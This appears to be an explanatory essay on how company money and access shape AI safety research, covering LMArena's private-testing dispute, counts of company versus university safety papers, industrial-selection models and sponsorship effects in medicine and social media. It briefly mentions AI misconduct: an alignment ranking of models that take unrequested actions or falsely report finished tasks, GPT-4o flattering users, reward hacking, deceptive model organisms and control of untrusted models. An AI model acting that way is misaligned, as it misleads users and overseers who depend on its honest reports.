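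In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' votes. Arena therefore ranks models made by its own customers. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. When the company raised its first round of funding, it promised to stay neutral and never to put revenue ahead of "community trust or great science."

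The main criticism of the ranking came just before any of this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million votes on 243 models and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on the site, then published the score of only one. Meta had at least 27 private versions on the site before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories.

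Testing several versions of a model privately and picking the highest score can raise the result even if the versions are equally good. Each score reflects the version's true strength plus some luck in the votes, and the highest score tends to be a lucky one. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of ten averages about 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9σ, and the best of 50 about 2.2σ.

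Much of the dispute is about this number. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. Chance alone would produce an 11-point gain if σ were about 5 points.

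Singh and colleagues also tested this in practice by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the difference was noise because the margins of error overlapped. That does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one. LMArena's better argument is that new votes do remove the effect of luck over time.

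New votes will not remove a real difference between versions. Two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps a developer find its best model. Singh and colleagues fear that the developer finds the one Arena's voters like best. In their experiment, training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, Arena-Hard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the site itself.

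The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It also said that in 2025 it had helped Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, to test nine unreleased models, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had 13 authors, eight of whom worked for Cohere. Singh and colleagues had disclosed that they submitted models, and attributed Cohere's four private versions on the main leaderboard to their own experiments. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to please its users.

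*The Leaderboard Illusion* probably overstated the size of the bias, but it was right about the mechanism. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but it did not adopt the paper's main recommendation, to publish every score. The abstract of the version accepted by NeurIPS referred to "one provider" where the preprint had named Meta. Koyejo, one of the academic co-authors, now works at Meta.

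Developers were testing privately months before LMArena raised its first round of funding or sold anything, so its problems did not start when the university project became a business. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of them built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large developers. The project depended on these companies even while it was academic, because a ranking needs the best models and their owners decide whether to supply them. Revenue has since given it a second reason to keep them happy.

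In October 2026, Arena added a ranking of how well models are aligned, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) ("Arena's valuation nearly doubles in ten months to $3.1 billion"). The ranking measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. Arena described itself as the neutral third party that the world needs. Several OpenAI models came near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. There is no evidence that payment affected the order. But a developer that can test in private could pick the version that looks most honest to Arena's voters, which would matter more than picking the one with the most charming answers because this ranking bears directly on safety.

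### The case for partnerships, and the alternatives

Partnerships with companies give academics access to the systems that matter, and a professor who has never worked with a large model may spend years on a problem that companies have already solved or never had. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is an argument for such partnerships, because company and university researchers wrote it together, Cohere supplied data that academics could not have collected alone, and the paper embarrassed some of the largest companies in the field. But Cohere had an interest in showing that its rivals enjoyed an unfair advantage, whereas nobody in the industry has a similar interest in showing that all large models share some dangerous fault.

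Governments can supply computing power without that conflict. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives academics time on public supercomputers. Microsoft also offered the pilot $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Britain went further towards public ownership by funding Isambard-AI, a machine with 5,448 Nvidia chips at the University of Bristol, which opened in 2025. Researchers who use a public machine don't have to ask an AI company for chips, but the machine doesn't give them access to the inside of a closed model.

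New funds for open research have the same limit, and their money often comes from the industry as well. It may be well spent, but it comes from a small group of connected people and companies. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million, slightly more than half of it from Nvidia, to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build fully open models for science. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, so it gains from open models in a way that a company selling access to a closed model does not. The same year, Andy Konwinski, a founder of the software company Databricks, pledged $100 million to the Laude Institute, which funds computer scientists who work in the open. Its first large grant went to a new Berkeley laboratory led by Ion Stoica, who also helped to found LMArena. Konwinski's venture firm, Laude Ventures, had invested in LMArena, according to LMArena's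 *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*.

Schneier argues in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* that universities should not try to match industry pay, partly because the money might come from the same billionaires who back the technology companies. He would rather give more power to junior researchers who have few resources. The pay data support him on practical grounds, since a university that paid one professor $1.9 million could have paid about five professors at its own top rate for the same money.

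### Which predictions of academic capitalism hold

The theory's idea of resource dependence holds up best, though in AI universities depend on companies more for computing power and access than for cash. The theory is weaker on where this dependence comes from. Slaughter and Leslie started from budget cuts, but in AI the pull from companies was much stronger. Top academic salaries rose by about 30% in real terms between 2001 and 2021, while top salaries in industry more than tripled, so restoring public funding to its old level would leave most of the pay gap in place.

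The theory also predicts that universities will profit from selling what they discover. Arena is a spectacular but unusual example. AI companies mostly hire the researchers instead, and the university gets no license fee when a professor leaves. It may even end up paying for the company's product. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff's triple helix model predicted that companies' need for academic talent would give universities bargaining power. Companies do need the talent, but they can bargain with each professor separately.

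The most important prediction for safety research is that dependence on companies changes which questions academics ask. Pay and career data cannot be used to test this, but they show that the people best qualified to check a company's claims increasingly work for a company or need the company's permission to check them. The only way to learn whether academics who stay at universities avoid awkward subjects is to compare what they study with what they might have studied.

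## What counts of AI safety papers show

Although nobody has a list of the safety questions that researchers might have studied, the subjects that companies and universities choose can be compared. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) did this for papers from January 2020 to March 2025, covering five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They concluded that companies study models in the laboratory and neglect the harm that products do once people use them, and they attributed much of this neglect to commerce.

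### Sorting and counting the papers

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly by searching the OpenAlex database for terms such as "language model" and "GPT." OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they took Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites, leaving out system cards.

To find the safety papers, the researchers first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained at least one of 23 terms, such as "risk," "bias" or "testing." This removed about half. One of OpenAI's smaller language models then read the remaining titles and abstracts and rejected most of them. It sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and risks after deployment. Each paper could go into only one category, so a paper on a test for racial bias might count as testing or as bias. The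 preprint reports no check of the model's choices against those of human readers.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. Suppose two Anthropic researchers, one Stanford professor and two people from outside the sample write a paper that is cited 100 times. Anthropic gets 0.4 of a paper and 40 citations, Stanford gets 0.2 of a paper and 20 citations, and the rest is not counted. This method reduced the 1,178 safety papers to 693, with 438 credited to the universities and 255 to the companies.

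Fractional counting gives each author equal credit, regardless of how much work each did. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, credits each paper to the organization that appears to have led it. Under that rule, Anthropic would get either full credit for the imaginary paper or none.

### Who publishes more, and who gets cited

The universities published more generative AI papers than the companies (3,578 against 1,527, after adjusting for authorship), but the company papers had more citations (119,845, or an average of 78 each, against 78,858, or an average of 22 each). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

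Safety and reliability also made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers, about one in six compared with one in eight at the universities, so the companies are not neglecting safety research as a whole.

A few papers account for much of the citation gap. For the OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, the data contained only an early version with no citations. The full paper had 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company total by about 11%. Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar citation advantage for company-funded papers.

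Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, another LessWrong post, concludes from the companies' recent output that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from 2023. Its author acknowledges that the analysis counts every publication equally, although a publication can mean quite different things at different companies.

### What the companies study and what they leave

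Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and their work on both accelerated. The universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias, including work on why a model makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others, for example in medical triage or hiring. Companies wrote little about policy or about risks after deployment.

Most of the testing took place before release. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to examine the testing papers and estimated that only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use. The proportion was about the same for companies and universities.

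The AI Disclosures Project team also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords in eight areas where they thought the risks of everyday use were high. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, which are 4% and 6% of the two groups' generative AI papers. Only 18% of the matching papers on finance and 26% of those on medicine were safety papers. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the team's own summary, wrongly says that 96% of the companies' safety output stops before deployment, because the 4% is a share of all their generative AI papers, not just those on safety.

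Dividing the count for each area by the group's total output shows where the two groups differ:

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Influence on behavior | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
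| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate. This makes commercial sense, because customers don't want a chatbot that invents facts. Without the accuracy papers, the shares would be about 3% for companies and 5% for universities, so the overall figures understate the difference in the other areas.

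Most of that difference comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. The two groups wrote at similar rates about areas where a company might most fear a lawsuit or an inspector, such as copyright and auditing, though the numbers are tiny. The search terms were also crude. "Influence on behavior" included reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well in training, and alignment researchers study that for their own reasons. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

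### The commercial explanation

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have the best data on the harm their products do and the most to lose by publishing it. The AI Disclosures Project's summary gives an example from the spring of 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted afterwards that it had no specific evaluations for tracking this behavior in deployment. The AI Disclosures Project blames the behavior on competition for market share. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought it was an honest technical mistake by a company that cared more about useful answers than about keeping people hooked. The missing evaluations are consistent with either view.

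*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an earlier study, looked at incentives subject by subject. It collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about better ways to train models on human feedback. Another 24% were about explaining the computations inside models, 13% were about robustness and 11% about safety evaluations. No paper was mainly about the risks of several AI systems interacting, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

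Delaney and colleagues then considered how each subject might help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique, made chatbots much more helpful. Only one of the 80 papers was about "model organisms," which are models that researchers deliberately build to show a dangerous trait such as deception. This research does badly by these criteria because it may alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that has demonstrated a danger may find it harder to deny negligence later.

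Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, fits this explanation less well. It was the second-largest subject even though its commercial benefits were indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers. A reader commenting on *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the LessWrong post about the study, asked why the list of subjects likely to need outside support left out the control of untrusted models. The reader pointed out that companies had published nothing on it and had little incentive to. It is also easier to find an incentive that matches a count after the fact than to predict the count.

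Strauss and colleagues say that their results broadly confirm this earlier map, but the two studies are not independent because the later one reused Delaney's collection of OpenAI and Anthropic papers. Delaney and colleagues also excluded research on systems already in use, so their map could not have shown whether companies neglected that research.

### Other explanations

Universities study everyday harms only somewhat more than companies do, and 94% of their generative AI papers also fall outside the eight areas, which suggests that commerce is not the whole explanation. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a much larger count, suggests that the neglect is common across the field. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 1.1% on data from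 participants. Silva did not separate companies from universities, so these figures cannot be used to compare the two.

Comparative advantage may explain part of the difference. Universities have medical schools and companies have the largest models, so each may study what it is equipped to study. This fits the large gap in medicine, but it fits interpretability less well. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability especially suitable for universities because it does not need the largest models and produces publishable papers, yet Anthropic took it up early and did a lot of it.

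Outsiders also lack data. Professors cannot study millions of private conversations they are not allowed to see, which largely explains why universities write so little about products in use. It does not explain why companies publish so little, because they have the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists real obstacles that companies face, namely the protection of users' privacy, the lack of infrastructure for sharing findings and the difficulty of drawing conclusions about impact from records of use. But Strauss and colleagues point out that the records could also expose a company to lawsuits by revealing bias or manipulation. If companies withhold data for that reason, the shortage of data is itself a result of commerce and not a separate explanation for the lack of research.

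Researchers' beliefs are a stronger rival explanation. Many people who work on AI safety think that the gravest danger is a highly capable model that escapes human control. They would want to study models in the laboratory even if their employer had nothing to sell. In the IEEE Access version of *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) name both concern about existential risk and commercial pressure as causes of the shift. Even so, only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers had control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk as their main subject. Fear of catastrophe may still have motivated many of the 761 papers on interpretability, but the classification does not record motives.

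Comparing companies with nonprofits could help to show whether the companies neglect everyday harms because of what their safety teams believe or for commercial reasons, but Strauss and colleagues included no nonprofits. METR and Redwood Research worry about many of the same dangers as the companies' safety teams but do not sell a model. If such groups neglected everyday harms just as much, belief would be enough to explain the neglect, whereas the commercial explanation would gain support if they studied those harms much more.

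The six universities in the sample are all American and strong in computer science. According to *AI safety*, a set of figures from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, Tsinghua University in Beijing produced 145 English-language articles on AI safety between 2019 and 2024, more than any of the six. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore were also among the leaders. The LessWrong count found a verified link to a known safety organization, program or funder in only about 600 of some 2,300 conference papers on safety, so a few famous institutions are a poor guide to the field. The sample also left out Character.AI, which families have sued over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

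However, a wider sample might not make universities look better. Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Ai Governance*, compared academic work on how organizations govern AI with reports from outside academia. The academic work tended to emphasize principles and controls before deployment, while the other reports more often covered oversight afterwards. This literature is different from technical safety research, but it suggests that academics can neglect products in use even when they have no products of their own to protect.

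Commerce is a good explanation for the companies' interest in accuracy and in training on human feedback. It is less convincing as the main reason for neglect that universities largely share, unless universities are following the companies' lead. Asymmetrical convergence predicts that they would, but these studies cannot test this because none of them followed individual researchers over time.

### The division between safety and ethics

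AI safety research appears to neglect everyday harm partly because researchers classify much of the work on it as AI ethics, which has its own conferences. In Silva's data, safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. About 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. None of the safety papers named Black communities.

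Silva deliberately used the narrow definition of safety found in companies' own risk frameworks, and classified most work on social bias as ethics. The contrast therefore results partly from the definition, as Silva acknowledges. But the definition also has consequences outside the study. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as an ethics problem, so a count of safety papers would leave out evidence that a safety measure does harm.

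In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analyzed coauthorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, with separate figures of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The total can be higher than both because a collaboration between the fields lowers each field's figure but counts only once in the total. The division is real, but 83.1% exaggerates it. The three figures fit together exactly if one leaves out collaborations with authors who had worked on both subjects. Such authors made up 51% of the network, although a single keyword from the other field was enough to put someone in this group.

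Roytburg and Miller also emphasize that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When they shuffled the two labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole network rather than of the division between the fields.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, examines how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field, using 3,555 papers from the two main ethics conferences and a collection of safety research. A language model classified 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers as never referring to the other field, and 95.4% of all the papers as not engaging seriously with it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of these classifications. They agreed with the model only moderately at first, and more closely after reading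 its explanations and revising some of their own scores.

"Disengagement" may also be too harsh a word for a paper on something like random errors in a robot's sensors, which has little reason to discuss discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding and lobbying may drive much of the hostility between the fields, but they did not study either. The division helps explain how companies can publish a lot on safety and little on bias, since they can hire from one community and not the other.

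### Local and commissioned research

Outside researchers heavily cite the companies' work on alignment and testing, which suggests that this work is useful outside the company and so is not "local" in Ziman's sense. A citation does not prove, however, that the citing researchers used a method on another developer's model. A study of how one chatbot affects its own users would be more local than most of what the companies publish, so in this respect Strauss and colleagues are complaining that company research is not local enough.

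"Commissioned" fits better, because the companies' favorite subjects include several that make a model easier to sell, as one would expect if the work served the employer's goals. But a list of subjects does not show who chose them. A manager may have ordered a project on human feedback, or a researcher may have proposed it and a manager agreed to pay for it. The counts also cannot show whether company money changed what university groups studied, because Strauss and colleagues did not record who funded the papers.

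Disinterestedness is even harder to judge from a choice of subjects. One company might study only alignment and publish every failure, while another might study addiction thoroughly and keep the results to itself. Counts of published papers would make the first company look worse. The counts can still show which questions have gone unanswered in public, and Ziman's worry about "the whole truth" applies to those questions even when every published answer is honest.

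Comparing the companies with one another would give better evidence of their motives than the pooled figures do. All five have reason to worry about copyright, but their chatbots differ. By 2025 Meta, for example, had loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play. If companies without such a product studied emotional dependence on chatbots and Meta avoided it, self-interest would be a likely explanation. However, in more than five years the five companies together produced the equivalent of only six papers on any kind of influence over behavior, too few for this comparison.

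## How funding can bias a field without fraud

Company money can bias a field's conclusions no matter who chooses the subjects of research. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) describe how a company can mislead a whole field by paying honest scientists to go on doing what they already do. They call this industrial selection, and it can happen wherever researchers use different methods, productive researchers gain influence, and a company can choose whom to fund.

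One example is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat sets off most heart attacks, so some cardiologists around 1980 expected the drugs to save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by how many patients died. Morganroth and Winkle instead measured how well the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. This took days or weeks rather than years and cost far less.

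Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with the companies, but their money made him very productive and influential. By 1986 even researchers without company funding were using the quick measure. In 1989 a large randomized trial, in which many company-funded researchers played leading roles, found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

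### A model with honest researchers

Holman and Bruner built a simulation to show that this could happen even if money had no effect on anyone's judgment. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug and giving no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without treatment and 45% of the time with the drug. In each round, each researcher tries whichever option currently seems better on 50 to 100 patients, then updates on their own and their colleagues' results using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

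Researchers define success in slightly different ways, so the drug's apparent success rate varies among them, following a bell curve centered on 45%. The company funds researcher *i* if that researcher's rate, pᵢ, exceeds 0.45 + T, where T is a threshold such as 0.03. The money adds F patients to the researcher's total in each round and changes nothing else. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone still in the field. The chance of copying a particular researcher equals that person's share of all the patients studied, because productive scientists train more students.

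As a simplified example of this drift, suppose all 20 researchers test the drug on 75 patients each. Four use a method that gives a 55% success rate, and the other 16 use methods that give 42.5%, so the average is 45%. The company then pays for each researcher who uses the favorable method to test 100 more patients.

| Researchers using the favorable method | Company funding | Their share of all patients | Drug's apparent success rate |
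|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | No | 20% | 45.0% |
| 4 of 20 | Yes | 37% | 47.1% |
| 8 of 20 | No | 40% | 47.5% |
| 8 of 20 | Yes | 61% | 50.1% |

At first the funding is not enough to make the drug look better than no treatment. But it raises the next newcomer's chance of learning the favorable method from 20% to 37%, so the number of researchers using that method tends to grow. Once eight researchers use it, rather than the 13 needed without the funding, the pooled evidence favors the drug, even though nobody has faked a result or changed a method to please the company. In the full simulation, researchers who doubt the drug also stop trying it, so they produce no more evidence against it.

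Funding did no harm in the simulation if everyone used the same method, since the company then couldn't select researchers by their methods. The more the methods varied, the less often the researchers settled on the better option, and company money made this worse. Public money made it worse still if the agency rewarded productivity. For example, if the company funds 20 more patients for a researcher who could study only 60 alone, the researcher reaches 80, passes the agency's threshold of 75 and wins a public grant too. The field did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work when judging applicants.

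Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, reject Holman and Bruner's assumption that a company could know each scientist's bias in advance. In their simulation, the company starts without this knowledge, funds scientists partly at random and learns from the results whom to fund again. With 100 scientists and 400 rounds, the company still often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth. A second funder that chose scientists at random largely counteracted the company, but it could support as many scientists as it liked. A public agency with a small fraction of the industry's budget might achieve much less.

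According to the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, simulations of industrial selection provide a counterexample to the belief that money biases science only by corrupting researchers. They cannot show how often such selection happens. In AI safety, quick automated tests could have the same role that suppressing irregular heartbeats had in cardiology. Most of the safety papers in Silva's count relied on these tests, but researchers may have chosen them because they are cheap and convenient, and nobody has shown that funders made them popular.

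### Sponsored and independent trials in medicine

The best evidence that sponsorship is associated with favorable results comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had no manufacturer sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. There was too little evidence to draw a conclusion about harmful effects.

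Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often. Companies may sponsor trials of better drugs, or compare their drugs with weaker ones, so the review cannot show how much of the difference sponsorship caused.

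In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials of Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across many antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial, an increase of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. Sponsorship also raised the chance that a drug would be rated the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%.

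Most of this effect seems to come from companies leaving some trials unpublished. When Oostrom added each known unpublished trial to the data once, the effect shrank by 20%. It would shrink by about 90% if there were three missing trials for every one in the sample, with results like those of the known unpublished ones. That ratio is a rough guess. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explained only about 4% of the effect, though the margin of error was wide.

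If Oostrom is right, a reader could examine every published trial, find nothing wrong and still overestimate the drug. This is Ziman's distinction between "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth." Her results are less informative about industrial selection because she compared trials on the same standard outcomes, so she would not have detected a company that favored researchers who used an unusual measure, as the makers of the heart drugs did.

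### Influence on social media research

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies can bias the study of their own products without fraud. Nearly all of the evidence concerns social media, particularly Meta, so it cannot show that the same things happen in AI safety.

Suppressing unwelcome results is the simplest way to bias a field and the hardest to detect. Online platforms record what their users do, so they are more likely than most companies to come across evidence of harm. Their researchers usually need permission to publish, and Google DeepMind also has rules on what its AI researchers may publish. Four Meta staff members told the US Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children who used its virtual-reality devices. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors'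 privacy.

A company can also publish only its successes. In 2023 Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several organizations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the bans came during a surge in hate speech in 2020. Hate speech rose and then fell on all platforms, so some of the decline might have happened without the bans. They know of no paper in which Facebook reported that a measure against hate speech had failed. They suspect that some measures did fail, but only the company's records could show whether they are right.

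Researchers also choose how strong the evidence must be when they design a study. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. In a 2010 paper on the benefits of Facebook for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted p < 0.1. A later experiment, which Meta ran with academics, found that people who stopped using the platform before the 2020 election cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but correcting for the number of effects tested gave a q-value of 0.076. The researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would have counted as an effect by the standard of the 2010 paper.

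Corrections of this kind are good practice. If researchers test 20 effects that do not exist, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. The paper that claimed a benefit is therefore the weaker one, and a reader who simply counted "significant" findings would get too flattering a picture. The comparison does not show that anybody chose a threshold to protect Meta. The two papers appeared 14 years apart and had no authors in common, and standards had become stricter in the meantime.

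In most experiments on social media, participants also give it up for only a few weeks. Such short experiments may miss harm that takes years to develop, just as the heart-drug trials were too short to count deaths.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat industrial selection as one form of selective funding. Another is paying for sound research that draws attention away from the funder's product. Coca-Cola, for example, funded work on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Exercise does matter, but people who hear mostly about exercise will think less about sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a parallel in studies by Meta and other platforms that focus on what users do rather than on how the platforms work.

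Finally, companies decide who gets their data. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing program with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data. They had already published several papers when it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. There is no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the academics could not independently check what they were given.

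### Independence by permission

The voting result came from a large project on Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 US election. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had complete independence and that it did not pay them. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who observed the work throughout, largely confirmed that they were free to do honest research. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he and several researchers said that Meta supplied virtually all the data they asked for and did not try to influence the research.

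Wagner advised against using Meta's 2020 election project as a model, though he judged its studies rigorous and trustworthy. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he discussed his verdict that the academics had "independence by permission." Meta had picked the two academic leaders, who already had ties to the company, and every experimental design needed its approval. The academics could report whatever they found, but only about questions Meta had agreed to.

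Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, which reduced the amount on the platform. The researchers did not disclose this when they published, so referees could not consider it. If Facebook was less harmful than usual during the experiment, the results may be a poor guide to ordinary times. Meta's head of public affairs, Nick Clegg, nevertheless cited the studies as further evidence that the platforms' main features did little political harm. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that some of the academic authors disagreed with this reading.

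An academic who gets early access to an AI model also depends on the developer's permission. After the release, though, outsiders can put their own questions to the chatbot and repeat some of the developer's tests. Researchers studying Facebook had no comparable option, because nobody outside Meta can change what millions of people see in their feeds.

### The comparison with tobacco

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla made the best-known case that technology companies treat academics as cigarette makers once did. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They set up a body that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it had funded nearly 2,600 scientific papers with more than $130 million in grants. Most of the money went to research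 unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the lawyers who often controlled the funding rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, identify four things that tobacco companies got from funding academics:

- a reputation for social responsibility;
- influence over universities' decisions and events;
- influence over the questions scientists asked;
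- contact with sympathetic academics who could speak for the industry.

The brothers argue that funding from technology companies can have the same effects as tobacco funding, whether or not anyone intends them. They do not claim to have proved intent, because litigation had not forced technology companies to release their internal documents, as it had the tobacco companies.

One study looked at the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those who had written about AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 of 33 (58%) had received money from a large technology company at some point. If past jobs and student funding also count, the figure was 32 of 33. The share with direct funding was also 58% among AI professors in general (48 of 83). Companies were funding AI researchers broadly, and there is no sign in these numbers that they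 singled out their potential critics. There was too little information to classify another 16 ethics researchers, and the count would not include gifts to universities as institutions.

The comparison between technology companies and cigarette makers divided academics. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that reviewers at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial." Abdalla and Abdalla chose it partly for its shock value, after colleagues told them that peer review was enough to protect research from funders. They also acknowledge its limits. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarette makers, and harm from an algorithm is much harder to trace than a death from lung cancer.

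A further objection is that AI companies publicize some of the dangers of their products, whereas tobacco companies denied the main danger of theirs. Anthropic, for example, warned that Mythos 5.1 could help people make weapons. A company that wanted only to reassure the public would be unlikely to publish such a warning.

Critics reply that the companies also gain from these warnings. Calling a model dangerous because it is so capable makes it sound like a good product, and large companies may find strict safety rules easier to meet than small rivals do. Talk of future catastrophe may also distract people from present harms such as bias or emotional dependence, much as exercise research distracted them from sugar.

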